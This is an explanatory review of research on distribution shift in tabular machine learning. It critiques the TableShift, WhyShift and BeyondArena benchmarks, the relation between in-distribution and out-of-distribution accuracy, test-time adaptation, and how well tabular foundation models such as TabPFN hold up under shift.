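TableShift included the first large comparison of standard models and robust-learning methods on shifted tables, covering 19 methods and 15 tasks. Gardner and colleagues concluded that no method consistently beat boosted trees, that robust-learning methods narrowed the shift gap only by lowering ID accuracy, and that the gap grew with label shift. They also found that models with higher ID accuracy tended to have higher OOD accuracy. If that held generally, researchers could improve OOD accuracy by improving ID accuracy, and there would be less need for robustness research specific to tables.

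### How TableShift compared the methods

Nine of the 19 methods use standard training. Four are the usual choices for tables: XGBoost, LightGBM, CatBoost and a plain neural network. The other five are neural networks designed for tables, such as FT-Transformer and NODE, which imitates an ensemble of trees.

The remaining ten are robust-learning methods, all built on the plain network. DRO and group DRO minimise a worst-case loss, and two other versions of DRO guard against changes in how common each label is. The other six are domain generalization methods, including IRM, DANN and CORAL. MMD resembles CORAL but measures the difference between sources differently, MixUp blends rows from different sources, and VREx penalises differences in loss between sources.

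For each method and task, Gardner and colleagues ran 100 trials with different settings, such as the depth of the trees or the learning rate. They kept the model with the highest accuracy on ID validation rows and tested it on ID and OOD test rows.

The domain generalization methods need at least two training sources, which only ten tasks have. The methods ran on nine of these, leaving out ASSISTments because it has about 700 sources (schools that used a tutoring program) and training on that many was impractical.

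Gardner and colleagues kept only tasks with a significant gap. They used a realistic split suggested by research on the subject if the tuned trees lost at least a point on it. Otherwise, as often happened, they held out each value of a plausible column in turn, such as each region of the United States, and kept the split on which the tree models lost most. The gaps are therefore larger than a typical change of region would produce. The search also biases the comparison slightly against trees, which makes their good results more convincing.

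### How much of the gap is label shift?

The table gives the shift gap, in percentage points, of whichever of XGBoost and LightGBM did better on validation rows. For comparison, the last column gives the gap of a constant rule that assigns everyone the label more common in the ID data.

| Prediction | What separates ID from OOD rows | Share with the outcome, ID → OOD | Gap of tuned trees | Gap of constant rule |
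|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pupil's next answer is correct (ASSISTments) | School | 69.5% → 43.7% | −34.49 | −25.8 |
| Borrower falls 90 days behind | Outside estimate of credit risk | 25.5% → 56.9% | −22.58 | −31.4 |
| Person has public health insurance | Disability | 22.4% → 63.6% | −14.46 | −41.2 |
| College has a low completion rate | Type of college | 12.7% → 31.1% | −11.16 | −18.4 |
| Intensive-care patient dies in hospital | Type of insurance | 8.5% → 12.4% | −6.30 | −3.9 |
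| Sepsis begins within six hours | Time already spent in intensive care | 1.2% → 7.5% | −6.05 | −6.3 |
| Diabetic patient returns within 30 days | Source of admission | 41.6% → 49.4% | −5.94 | −7.8 |
| Child has high blood lead | Poverty | 2.9% → 8.0% | −5.12 | −5.1 |
| Diabetes | Race | 12.7% → 17.4% | −4.48 | −4.7 |
| High blood pressure | Body mass index | 40.2% → 58.4% | −4.36 | −18.2 |
| Long stay in intensive care | Type of insurance | 39.8% → 45.6% | −3.39 | −5.8 |
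| Person voted | Region | 80.4% → 75.4% | −2.58 | −5.0 |
| Household receives food stamps | Region | 19.1% → 22.0% | −2.39 | −2.9 |
| Unemployment | Education | 3.4% → 5.2% | −1.28 | −1.8 |
| Income of $56,000 or more | Region | 32.1% → 39.8% | −1.25 | −7.7 |

The constant rule's gap comes entirely from the difference in label shares between the two groups. If 2.9% of children have high blood lead in one group and 8.0% do in the poorer group, a rule that predicts no child has high blood lead scores 97.1% on the first group and 92.0% on the second. All 12 methods that ran on this task got exactly these two scores. Their gap of −5.12 points therefore reflects the higher rate of high blood lead among poorer children and doesn't show how well any model copes with shift.

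In five tasks (lead, sepsis, diabetes, unemployment and home equity loans), no method beat the constant rule by more than one point of ID accuracy. Accuracy is a poor measure for rare outcomes. A clinic choosing which children to give a blood test would want to know whether a model ranks those with high lead levels above the others, which AUC measures. AUC can also fall under shift on *TableShift* datasets. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports a lower AUC OOD than ID for every tabular foundation model it compares on the lead, voting and home equity tasks.

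Gardner and colleagues measured label shift by squaring the difference between the label's share in the original data and its share in the shifted data. This gives (0.080 − 0.029)² = 0.0026 for lead and 0.17 for public health insurance. The measure had a correlation of about 0.7 with the size of the accuracy gap. Some of that correlation is arithmetic, since a model that mostly predicts the common label must lose accuracy when that label becomes less common.

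Training for label shift didn't help. On public health insurance, the label version of group DRO fell from 77.6% to 36.4%, the same score as a rule that always makes the same prediction.

Their measures of covariate and concept shift had no clear relation to the gap. I give this result little weight. The measure of concept shift passes the ID and OOD features through a trained network and compares the network's internal values, so it never uses the OOD labels. If a local employer closed and the same applicants started to default more often, the measure would stay at zero. It also ranges from 0.01 on the lead task to about 47 billion on the task about long intensive-care stays, so it probably depends mostly on the number and scale of the columns. The result therefore doesn't count against the finding by Liu and colleagues that concept shift caused most of the large losses on their tables.

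### Did any method beat boosted trees?

Gardner and colleagues divided each method's OOD accuracy on a task by the best OOD accuracy on that task, then averaged these ratios over tasks. CatBoost averaged 99.4%. The next seven methods, including XGBoost, LightGBM, FT-Transformer, group DRO and the plain network, averaged between 96.1% and 96.8%. IRM averaged 91.0%, and VREx had the lowest average at 87.6%.

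On 11 of the 15 tasks, a boosted-tree model had or tied for the highest out-of-distribution accuracy. On the other four, the most accurate model beat the best tree model by at most 0.6 points, and their 95% confidence intervals overlapped.

CatBoost's lead is less solid than it looks. More than half of its advantage over XGBoost comes from the home equity task, where CatBoost scored 58.2% on OOD rows and XGBoost scored 43.1%, matching the constant rule. XGBoost was ahead on the ID test rows, by 74.5% to 72.7%, but with only 278 rows that is a difference of five borrowers. It would have been hard to tell the two models apart from validation accuracy on another 278 rows, yet their OOD accuracy differed by 15 points.

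Scores on some tasks also depend on the random seed used in training. When Gardner and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with new seeds, most scores barely changed. But FT-Transformer's OOD accuracy on the college task was 85.9%, 85.0% and 83.0% in three runs, so a lead of a point or two on that task is weak evidence that one model is better than another.

To test whether the robust methods did badly because they used a plain network, Gardner and colleagues trained three stronger networks (FT-Transformer, NODE and a residual network) with group DRO on five tasks. Group DRO gave higher OOD accuracy in four of the 15 comparisons, the same in four and lower in seven. Three of the four gains were on voting and fell within the margin of error. The test is weaker than 15 comparisons would suggest, because one of the five tasks was blood lead, where nothing could have made a difference.

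Results on other benchmarks are similar. Kolesnikov compared standard training with nine robust methods on Wild-Tab's three tables with numeric labels. In the runs on a third of the training data, standard training had the lowest OOD error on the weather table, 1.615, and the highest error of any method was 1.658. On the two tables of ship power consumption, the best robust method beat standard training by 0.4% and 1.5%, well within the variation between runs.

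In WhyShift, Liu and colleagues found that tree ensembles did well on the new population in six of seven settings. They lost at least as much accuracy as other models, but they started with higher ID accuracy and kept some of that advantage. DRO was competitive in three settings and behind in the rest, and its results depended heavily on how it was configured. Methods for unbalanced or unfair data, built on XGBoost, did about as well as XGBoost alone.

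### Did robust methods narrow the gap?

Gardner and colleagues report weak evidence that robust methods narrow the gap, at the cost of ID accuracy. Their averages seem to show this clearly, with a gap of about 7 points for CatBoost and the plain network and 4 for group DRO. But the averages cover different tasks. Group DRO has no score on ASSISTments, the task with by far the largest gap, and CatBoost and the plain network do. Averaging the published scores over the nine tasks that all these methods completed gives a different result:

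| Method | Published average, ID → OOD | Gap | Average on the same nine tasks, ID → OOD | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | 86.2% → 79.4% (ten tasks) | −6.8 | 85.3% → 81.8% | −3.5 |
| Plain network | 84.5% → 77.4% (ten tasks) | −7.1 | 83.5% → 79.5% | −4.0 |
| Group DRO | 83.2% → 79.1% (nine tasks) | −4.1 | 83.2% → 79.1% | −4.1 |
| CORAL | 82.4% → 77.7% (nine tasks) | −4.7 | 82.4% → 77.7% | −4.7 |
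| IRM | 80.0% → 74.9% (nine tasks) | −5.1 | 80.0% → 74.9% | −5.1 |

On the same tasks, group DRO did no better than the plain network it is built on. It lost slightly less accuracy under shift than XGBoost, whose gap was −4.5. All six domain generalization methods had a wider gap and lower OOD accuracy than the plain network. The label version of group DRO comes closest to the pattern Gardner and colleagues describe, with a gap of −3.8, ID accuracy 1.7 points below the plain network's, and OOD accuracy 1.5 points below.

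Some of the robust methods had effectively stopped using the features. On diabetes, food stamps and hospital readmission, DANN and VREx score the same as the constant rule. A stronger or weaker penalty might have worked better, but the modeller had only in-distribution validation rows to choose by, and these can't be used to tell which penalty will help in a new population.

Reddy and colleagues suggest that standard training keeps up with methods designed for shift because those methods assume a stable relationship that hidden causes can break. They simulated several populations in which the outcome rises with a feature x, but a hidden cause makes both x and the outcome differ between populations. A linear model trained on the pooled data learned that the outcome falls as x rises. IRM, VREx and group DRO, which are designed for shift, behaved similarly.

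Suppose that a £1,000 increase in loan size raises the default rate by one point in every city, but people in richer cities borrow more and default less:

| | Loans (£ thousand) | Default rates |
|---|---|---|
| Poorer city | 8, 10, 12 | 28%, 30%, 32% |
| Richer city | 18, 20, 22 | 18%, 20%, 22% |

A line through all six points falls by about 0.8 points per £1,000, so it gets the direction wrong for every borrower. The lender can fix this by adding a column with the city's average loan, m. For a loan of x thousand pounds, the formula 40 + x − 2m then fits both cities exactly.

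In their simulation, Reddy and colleagues made the same repair using each population's mean, spread and quantiles, and recovered the right direction. For a new city, the lender would need a batch of applications to compute m, and would have to trust that the pattern between two cities extends to a third.

### Does ID accuracy predict OOD accuracy?

In theory, a model's in-distribution (ID) accuracy tells us little about its out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy. The usual guarantees bound the difference between the two by a distance between the distributions. If the bound is 20 points, a model with 90% ID accuracy could have anything from 70% to 100% OOD accuracy. But *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) found a much closer relationship in practice. When many models' ID accuracy was plotted against their OOD accuracy on the same pair of datasets, the points lay close to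 a straight line. This held for a wide range of datasets and models, including image classifiers.

With a line like this, performance still drops under shift, but the best model on ordinary test data is usually also the best on shifted data, so a modeller can choose models without any shifted data. A robust method is then worth using only if it makes a model do better on shifted data than the line predicts.

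Gardner and colleagues reported the same pattern for tables, with a correlation of 0.81 between in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy across all tasks and methods. A regression that predicts OOD accuracy from ID accuracy and label shift explained 99.3% of the variation (R²) according to a figure caption and 99.6% according to the text.

An R² of 0.99 is hard to reconcile with the scores. The same regression on XGBoost's 15 results gives an R² of about 0.77, and it predicts 78% accuracy for the new schools in ASSISTments, where XGBoost scored 59%. The 0.99 probably arises because statistical software often measures variation from zero instead of from the mean when a regression has no constant term. R² calculated this way is also 0.99 for XGBoost's results. Almost every accuracy is far above zero, so even a mediocre fit gets an R² close to 1 with this method.

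Liu and colleagues found much weaker relationships. For each of their seven pairs of populations, they plotted the ID and OOD accuracy of every method at every setting and fitted a line:

| Trained on → tested on | Share of loss due to concept shift | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Taxi rides, New York City → Bogotá | 100% | 0.511 |
| Income, California → Puerto Rico | 89% | 0.191 |
| Moving house, Mississippi → Hawaii | 82% | 0.371 |
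| Health insurance, Nebraska → Louisiana | 62% | 0.379 |
| Accidents, California → Oregon | 60% | 0.038 |
| Health insurance, 2010 → 2017 | 13% | 0.749 |
| Income, younger → older Californians | 0% | 0.841 |

ID accuracy predicts OOD accuracy well where covariate shift dominates and poorly where concept shift dominates. This makes sense, because a better model of the old p(y|x) is a better model of the new one only if the two are alike. However, the covariate group has only two pairs, and Liu and colleagues constructed one of them. Within the concept-shift group, R² doesn't consistently fall as the share of concept shift rises, since the taxi rides have both the largest share and the highest R².

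### How pooling tasks can create a trend

The two benchmarks also put different things on the same plot. Each of Liu and colleagues' plots covers one pair of populations. Gardner and colleagues' correlation of 0.81 covers 15 tasks at once, and some tasks are much easier than others. Suppose there are two tasks with three models each:

| | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Easy task, model A | 90% | 85% |
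| Easy task, model B | 91% | 84% |
| Easy task, model C | 92% | 83% |
| Hard task, model A | 60% | 55% |
| Hard task, model B | 61% | 54% |
| Hard task, model C | 62% | 53% |

Within each task, out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy falls by one point for every point gained in in-distribution (ID) accuracy, so the correlation is exactly −1. Across all six data points it is +0.99, because both accuracies are high on the easy task. A lender that trusted the pooled trend and picked model C would get the worst OOD accuracy on either task.

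TableShift's tasks differ in how well ID accuracy predicts OOD accuracy. On the college task, the correlation between the two over the 19 methods is about 0.92, so the best ID model is a good choice. On the home equity loans task, it is about −0.02 over the 12 methods that ran. On the blood lead task, it is undefined because all the methods scored the same. The correlation pooled across tasks describes none of these cases. It mostly shows that tasks that are easy before the shift tend to be easy after it.

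Pooling can also hide failures within a single test set. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* that the positive correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy on benchmarks is often an artefact of mixing unlike OOD examples. Their method, OODSelect, searches the OOD data for coherent subsets where this correlation does not hold.

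For a lender, the subset might be the self-employed. Suppose 900 of 1,000 new applicants are salaried and the other 100 are self-employed. Model A correctly classifies 90% of the salaried and 60% of the self-employed, or 87% overall. Model B correctly classifies 92% and 50%, or 87.8% overall. If B also has higher ID accuracy, the two models fit the line, even though B is less accurate for the self-employed.

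### When more ID accuracy means less OOD accuracy

In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) found that the relationship between in-distribution and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy can turn negative when the data are noisy and include nuisance features, which carry no real signal about the outcome. They proved a lower bound on the OOD error of a linear classifier under such conditions and showed the effect on synthetic and real data.

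Roughly, a model can fit mislabelled loans by using irrelevant columns, such as a branch code. This does little harm while the branch codes stay the same, but much more once the lender opens new branches or renumbers old ones. Tables with many columns and carelessly kept records seem to be at risk.

In the largest test of this on real tables, a 2026 study of data size, Rubachev and colleagues trained 95,700 plain networks on eight tables, with about 10,000 to 10 million weights per network. They saved the results of every run during training, so they could choose the best network by ID validation rows or by OOD ones without retraining.

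More training data improved results on out-of-distribution (OOD) rows, but larger networks did not do so consistently. About 100,000 weights were enough for the best OOD results on most of the tables. On in-distribution (ID) rows, larger networks did better on almost every table, and their advantage grew with the amount of data. A modeller with ten million rows who looks only at ID results will therefore keep choosing larger networks, with little or no OOD benefit.

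In-distribution and out-of-distribution results began to diverge only at around a million training rows. Only five of TableShift's tasks have more than that, which may explain why its results were more reassuring. Another possible reason is that Gardner and colleagues compared different methods, while Rubachev and colleagues compared sizes and settings of one kind of network.

In-distribution accuracy is a reasonable first filter for tabular models, since a model that does poorly on familiar data seldom does well on unfamiliar data. Among good models, it doesn't reliably predict which will do best on shifted data, particularly under concept shift and with very large training sets. The linear relationship between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy therefore gives less reason to skip studying robustness for tables than for images.

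### Adapting to the new population without labels

All the methods so far finish training before they are applied to the new population. Test-time adaptation adjusts a trained model using unlabelled rows from that population. It usually doesn't need the original training data, which suits banks and hospitals that can't share their records.

Test-time adaptation began with images, text and speech. An early version for tables, TabLog, works only with certain model designs. *AdapTable* (2024) proposes a method that works with any kind of model, recalibrating its confidence and adjusting its predictions to a new mix of labels. In support, the paper cites TableShift's finding that label shift correlates with the drop in performance on shifted data.

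The idea of a label adjustment is easiest to see in its textbook form, which is simpler than *AdapTable*'s procedure. If p(x|y) stays fixed, Bayes' rule says that the odds of default for any applicant change by the same factor:

new odds = old odds × [p_new(default) / p_old(default)] / [p_new(repay) / p_old(repay)]

The lender doesn't know the new default rate but can infer it from the features. In the original loan table, 72% of defaulters and 16% of repayers had a late payment on file. If the new default rate is q, the share of new applicants with a late payment should be 0.72q + 0.16(1 − q). The lender observes this share and solves for q.

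The next table applies this to the three shifts of the loan table, each of which raised the default rate from 25% to 40%.

| | Label shift | Covariate shift | Concept shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants with a late payment | 38.4% | 60% | 30% |
| Default rate the lender infers | 40% | 79% | 25% |
| True default rate | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Adjusted estimate for late payers (truth) | 75% (75%) | 94% (60%) | 60% (75%) |
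| Adjusted estimate for the rest (truth) | 18% (18%) | 55% (10%) | 10% (25%) |
| Accuracy before adjusting | 79% | 72% | 75% |
| Accuracy after adjusting | 79% | 40% | 75% |

Under label shift, the adjustment recovers every number exactly. Accuracy stays the same because no estimate crosses 50%, but a lender that sets interest rates by risk would gain a lot from the corrected estimates. Under concept shift, the features haven't changed, so the method detects no shift and makes no adjustment. Under covariate shift, it makes the predictions much worse. The lender has only advertised to people with patchy credit, but the method treats the extra late payers as evidence of a surge in defaults and ends up predicting that everyone will default.

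With a single yes-or-no feature, the lender can't tell which column of the table it is in, because any share of late payers between 16% and 72% fits some default rate. Real datasets have more features, and under label shift one value of q would have to fit the changes in all of them, so a lender could often catch the mistake.

Many TableShift tasks, including the home equity loans, probably don't meet the strict assumption either, so a correlation between the gap and the label shares supports this kind of adjustment less than it seems to.

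Cai and Ye object that the information these methods need may not exist when the model has to predict. In their experiments with dated tables, they withheld all information about the test period, so they left such methods out. A lender could collect a month of applications before adjusting its model, but it would have to use the old model to decide on that month's loans.

### Adapting with a few labelled rows

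Labels from the new population make adaptation much safer because they reveal concept shift. In *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024) compared 261,000 model configurations from 22 algorithms and found that 32 labelled rows are enough for models trained on language-model embeddings to adapt well. The result held when they varied the number of rows and the adaptation method.

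It is surprising that 32 rows can help much. In the recession example, the default rate at one income level rose from 16% to 34%. A 34% rate estimated from 32 loans has a standard error of √(0.34 × 0.66 / 32), or 8.4 points, so the lender would probably notice the 18-point rise but couldn't measure it closely. If the loans were divided equally between two income levels, the standard error for each would be about 12 points.

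Thirty-two rows are too few to train a model on a new table from scratch, but a model can use them to learn how to combine information it already has. This may be why a representation that brings in outside knowledge helps. However, all the populations came from the American Community Survey. A language model has learned a good deal about how jobs and incomes differ between US states, but it would have learned less about a manufacturer's sensor readings.

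A modeller can also use labelled rows to choose between models instead of changing one. Liu and colleagues tested this on the shift from California to Puerto Rico. When the validation rows were Californian, it made no significant difference whether they chose models by average accuracy, the worst subgroup's accuracy or the gap between subgroups. Choosing by accuracy on rows from Puerto Rico substantially improved both DRO and tree ensembles. DRO may therefore have performed poorly partly because of the rule that modellers must tune it without seeing the new population.

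Rubachev and colleagues' 2026 experiments suggest that a model can be chosen with few rows but needs more to improve. The researchers made the shift on three tables more severe by restricting the training data, for example by training a flight-delay model only on the pandemic months of 2020 and testing it on 2024. Plain networks chosen on rows closer to the test period generally held steady or improved as the training data grew. Increasing those validation rows from 5,000 to 40,000 made little difference to these networks. The researchers suggest that such networks might gain from refitting, which means also training on the validation rows after using them to choose the settings.

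## Do tabular foundation models change the picture?

Nearly all the models compared so far were trained from scratch on each table. A tabular foundation model is pretrained on millions of other tables before it is applied to the lender's loans, and such models now lead the rankings on randomly split data. Whether pretraining also helps on shifted rows depends on what the pretraining tables looked like.

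### How a prior-fitted network learns

Most of these models are prior-fitted networks (PFNs), which learn to imitate Bayesian prediction. Their developers write a program that generates artificial tables, and training runs as follows:

1. The program samples a data-generating process. Usually this is a structural causal model, a random graph in which each variable is a random function of the variables pointing to it, plus noise. Some variables become the features and one becomes the label.
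2. It draws rows from this process and splits them into context rows, which keep their labels, and query rows, whose labels it hides.
3. The network reads all the rows and predicts the query labels. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the error on those labels.
4. The program samples a new process and repeats the exercise, typically millions of times.

After training, the weights stay fixed. A lender, for example, supplies its past loans as context and its new applications as queries, and the network returns predictions in one pass. *Drift-Resilient TabPFN* trained each of its networks on 30,720,000 synthetic tables. Kong and colleagues, who built TabFM, also vary the number of columns, the missing entries, the label noise and the class balance from table to table.

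The processes the program can generate, and how often it generates each, make up the prior. *Seldon TFM family* (2026), a report on another group of such models, writes the prediction the network approximates as

p(y\*|x\*, D) = ∫ p(y\*|x\*, φ) p(φ|D) dφ

where D is the context, x\* is the new row, y\* is its label and φ is a process from the prior. Suppose the prior contains only two equally likely processes. In one, 16% of applicants at a certain income default, and in the other 34% do. The context has 20 loans at that income, of which 4 defaulted. That outcome is 2.3 times as likely under the first process, so Bayes' rule gives the two processes probabilities of 70% and 30%, and the estimate for a new applicant is

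0.70 × 16% + 0.30 × 34% = 21%

A real prior has too many processes to compute the integral. The network learns to approximate it, because the exact value gives the lowest average error over tables from the prior. *Seldon TFM family* adds that the method works on a real table to the extent that the table resembles those from the prior. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026), a review, concludes that no single generator is likely to cover the variety of real tables, which is why developers keep widening their priors.

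Some developers also train on real tables. According to the review, Real-TabPFN is trained first on synthetic tables alone, then on tables from OpenML and Kaggle. TabDPT is trained on real OpenML tables. With real tables, unlike synthetic ones, a table used for testing may have been in the training data. The review therefore checks its credit datasets for overlap with both models' known training data.

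### Where the assumption of no shift enters

The assumption enters at step 2, because one process produces both the context and the query rows. *When to Trust a PFN* points out that the network is therefore designed for the case where both follow the same distribution.

With the two-process prior and 200 old loans, of which 32 defaulted, the odds in favour of the 16% process are about 13 million to one. The network therefore estimates 16% for every new applicant at that income. If a recession has pushed the rate to 34%, more old loans only increase the odds in favour of the wrong process, because the prior includes no tables whose default rate changes between the context and the queries.

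Covariate shift is less of a problem in theory. If p(y|x) stays the same, the formula is right for any x\*, however rare such applicants were in the past. But the network only approximates the formula, and it was trained on queries from the same range as their context. If unemployment is 14% and the training table stopped at 10%, the query is unlike those the network was trained on. Prior Labs, the company behind TabPFN, offers a separate version of TabPFN-3 for predicting numeric labels when users want to extrapolate beyond the range of the training table. The lender still has to decide in advance whether the old trend will continue.

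The network cannot use information about the new applicants as a group, either. In TabFM, each query row draws information only from the labelled context, so an applicant's prediction does not depend on who else applies. Kong and colleagues chose this design to prevent leakage between test rows, but it also means that the model cannot detect when twice as many applicants as usual have a late payment on file.

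Updating the model becomes easier, because the lender can add recent loans to the context without training anything. But the old loans still affect the predictions. Suppose 20 recession loans with 7 defaults are added to the 200 old ones, and the table has no date column. Then 39 of the 220 loans have defaulted, and a network that treats them all as draws from one process will estimate a default rate of about 18%.

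### BeyondArena's comparison of 11 models

*Beyond IID* compared three foundation models (TabPFN-2.6, TabICLv2 and TabDPT) with eight other models on BeyondArena's 142 tables. The eight were a linear model, two kinds of random forest, the three usual boosted-tree packages, and the RealMLP and TabM neural networks. Each of the eight could use 25 random configurations and combine the best, while the foundation models ran at their default settings.

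Foundation models did best on tables with random splits and those with up to 10,000 training rows. They significantly outperformed everything else on half of the 142 tables and matched the best alternative on another 20%. Traditional models clearly beat them on the remaining 42. Most of these losses were on large or grouped tables.

Part of the deficit on large tables comes from the scoring. TabPFN-2.6 and TabDPT did not run on tables with more than 100,000 training rows, so the benchmark gave them the score of an untuned random forest there. But TabICLv2 did run on those tables and fell far behind, as did TabPFN-3, which the developers added later.

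The developers then fitted a model that predicts the rank of the best foundation model on each table from the table's size, split, number of columns and feature types. Only two properties had a significant effect: more than 100,000 training rows, and a grouped split. Temporal splits had none once size was accounted for. *Beyond IID* reports that 57% of the temporal tables are above the size limit, against 8% of the others, which gives these counts:

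| | Up to 100,000 training rows | More than 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal split | 9 tables | 12 tables |
| Random or grouped split | 111 tables | 10 tables |

Separating the effect of time from the effect of size therefore depends mostly on nine smaller temporal tables and ten large tables without a temporal split. With so few tables, the analysis could easily have missed a moderate effect of time. The developers' reading is still reasonable, but the lack of a significant effect doesn't show that time has no effect.

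The overlap may also explain a disagreement about TabPFN-3. In the model's own report, *TabPFN-3* (2026), it beats boosted trees with eight hours of tuning on tables of up to a million rows and 200 columns. More than half of BeyondArena's large tables have temporal splits, and some have many more columns, so the two results may come from different kinds of tables.

*Beyond IID* does not establish why grouped tables are hard for these models. One plausible reason is the prior. Suppose a bank's context has 1,000 transactions from 10 customers, and each customer is either a fraudster or not. A network trained on tables with independent rows may treat this as 1,000 pieces of evidence about fraud, when there are only 10. Preprocessing also contributes, since TabPFN-2.6 did better without the benchmark's treatment of grouped rows.

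The people who ran the comparison disclose that they have a stake in its results. Two of the ten co-wrote TabPFN-2.6 and TabPFN-3, two co-wrote TabICLv2, and four have ties to Prior Labs. One also co-wrote RealMLP, a competitor that gained a lot from tuning. These ties make their finding that their own models lose on large and grouped data more credible, but also give readers more reason to check the favourable results on small tables.

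Prior Labs' *Meet TabPFN-3.5* reports that TabPFN-3.5, which is newer than any model in the comparison, now ranks first on BeyondArena. The announcement gives no separate results for grouped, temporal or large tables, so it is unclear whether the new model has overcome those weaknesses.

BeyondArena ranks models only on shifted rows. Measuring how much a foundation model's performance drops under shift also requires its score on unshifted rows.

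### Nine models on three TableShift tasks

*Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, from July 2026, measures that loss. It covers four versions of TabPFN, two of TabICL, and Mitra, LimiX and TabFM, all at default settings. The three tasks, taken from TableShift, are home equity loans, high blood lead in children, and voting. TabFM and LimiX have no voting results because the table was too large to run them on at reasonable cost.

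The study subtracts OOD from ID performance, so its positive gaps are losses. They range from 0.003 to 0.060 in AUC. This looks tiny beside the 22.58 points of accuracy that boosted trees lost on the home equity task, but the two measures respond to different things. AUC compares the scores of defaulters with those of repayers. Strict label shift changes neither group's features, so the AUC stays the same however many more people default. The AUC of the original rule on the invented loan table shows this:

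| | Training table | Label shift | Covariate shift | Concept shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 81% | 79% | 72% | 75% |
| AUC | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.72 |

The study classifies the home equity task as label shift. Pure label shift would not lower AUC, so the losses the study measured must come from some other change in the borrowers or from chance.

These gaps, the largest of which was 0.060 for any model, could well be due to chance. On the home equity task's 278 ID test rows, an AUC of about 0.72 has a standard error of roughly 0.04. The lead task has 1,476 ID rows, but only about 43 of those children have high lead, so its standard error is similar. Repeating each run with five random seeds does not reduce this error, because the test rows stay the same.

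The study's ranking of shift types also contradicts itself. In its results, the loss is largest on the lead task, second largest on home equity and smallest on voting. The study later groups home equity with voting as the smallest losses, then concludes that label shift matters most, although home equity is its label-shift task. It also uses only one table for each type of shift, so its ranking cannot separate the effect of the shift type from the effect of the table.

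A more basic fault in the comparison of pretraining data is how the study classifies the models. It classes the four TabPFN versions and TabFM as pretrained on real tables, and finds that this group has higher OOD scores than the others but no smaller gaps. However, *TabPFN-3* describes that model as pretrained exclusively on synthetic data. Prior Labs says the same in its model cards for TabPFN-2.6 and for TabPFN-2.5, apart from a variant called Real-TabPFN-2.5. The credit review describes TabPFN v2 as pretrained on synthetic tables, and Kong and colleagues say that TabFM learned only from synthetic tables. A few pages after classing TabFM with the real-data models, the study itself says that TabFM learned from hundreds of millions of synthetic datasets.

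So the supposed real-data group learned from synthetic tables, and the study describes the remaining models as using synthetic generators too. It can't show whether real tables make a model more robust. It shows only that, on these three tasks, every family of foundation models tended to rank people less well in the new population.

The study claims to be the first of its kind, but *Drift-Resilient TabPFN* had tested the ordinary TabPFN on shifted tables in 2024. A month before the July study, *Are Tabular Foundation Models Robust to Realistic Query Distribution Shifts* (2026) had set up a test on microbiome data, which record the share of each kind of microbe in a sample. The test alters only the columns that carry little information about the label, then rescales every row so that the shares add up to one again. The rescaling also changes the informative columns, so the test is harder than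 one that changes only the less informative columns.

### Foundation models on later dates

*TabDivER* tested foundation models on TabReD's temporal splits. It left out two of the eight tables, loan defaults and driving times, because they have more than 500 columns. It reports accuracy for the two remaining tables with yes-or-no labels and R² for the four with numeric labels.

The paper also proposes TabDivER, a method for choosing the context for each new row. It picks between 512 and 2,048 past rows that are similar to the new one, but penalises rows that resemble those already chosen or many others in the table.

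| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy with TabDivER | R² | R² with TabDivER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LimiX | 86.7% | 86.5% | 0.532 | 0.532 |
| TabICL | 86.0% | 85.6% | – | – |
| LightGBM | 85.3% | – | 0.501 | – |
| XGBoost | 84.9% | – | 0.494 | – |
| TabDPT | 84.6% | 85.9% | 0.509 | 0.517 |
| TabPFN v2 | 84.4% | 85.0% | 0.495 | 0.508 |

LimiX beat both kinds of boosted tree, while TabDPT and TabPFN v2 performed about as well as the trees. The best foundation model still leads on later data, which fits BeyondArena's finding that a shift in time alone does not favour the older models. But the margins are small, and the accuracy column is an average over only two tables.

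Choosing the context helped the two weaker models and slightly hurt the two stronger ones. *TabDivER* suggests that TabICL already gets a varied context from its much larger random sample, and that LimiX already finds relevant rows well. TabDPT looks up the most similar rows, so it has the same trouble with outdated labels as the retrieval-based networks on TabReD. For a lender in a recession, the past applicants most like today's would nearly all have applied in better times. A more varied selection can help only if some of the loans on file come from the recession.

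### Training on tables that drift

If the no-shift assumption enters through the prior, developers can change the prior. *Drift-Resilient TabPFN* does this for gradual change over time. To generate a training table, it samples a causal model as usual, then lets a few of the links between variables strengthen or weaken over time. A second random causal model takes the date as input and sets how much each of these links changes, so several can change together. The network receives the date of every row and has to predict labels for rows from periods after the context ends. Depending on which variables become features and which becomes the label, the tables contain covariate shift, label shift, concept shift or a mixture of these.

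For example, suppose the default rate at one income level was 10%, 12%, 14% and 16% over four years, with equally many loans each year. A network that assumes one fixed process and gets no dates would estimate the average, 13%. A network trained on tables that drift over time can learn to continue the trend to 18%. Neither network helps with a recession that begins after the last loan in the context, because the data contains no trend that reflects it.

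The researchers compared their network with the ordinary TabPFN, boosted trees and methods from the Wild-Time benchmark on eight synthetic and ten real datasets. The other models could use the dates as a feature, ignore them, or train only on the latest period. The table shows the best result among these alternatives for each measure. Calibration error is the average difference between a model's confidence and how often it is right.

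| On later data | Synthetic, best alternative | Synthetic, drift-trained | Real, best alternative | Real, drift-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 66.5% | 75.4% | 71.2% | 73.6% |
| AUC | 0.749 | 0.844 | 0.820 | 0.822 |
| Calibration error | 0.164 | 0.126 | 0.083 | 0.062 |

The gains are large on synthetic tables, which shift in much the same way as the practice tables, but modest on real ones, where the 0.002 difference in AUC is well within the margin of error. The improved calibration is probably more useful to a lender that sets interest rates by risk. On familiar data from the real tables, the network was slightly less accurate than the ordinary TabPFN, at 81.4% against 82.2%.

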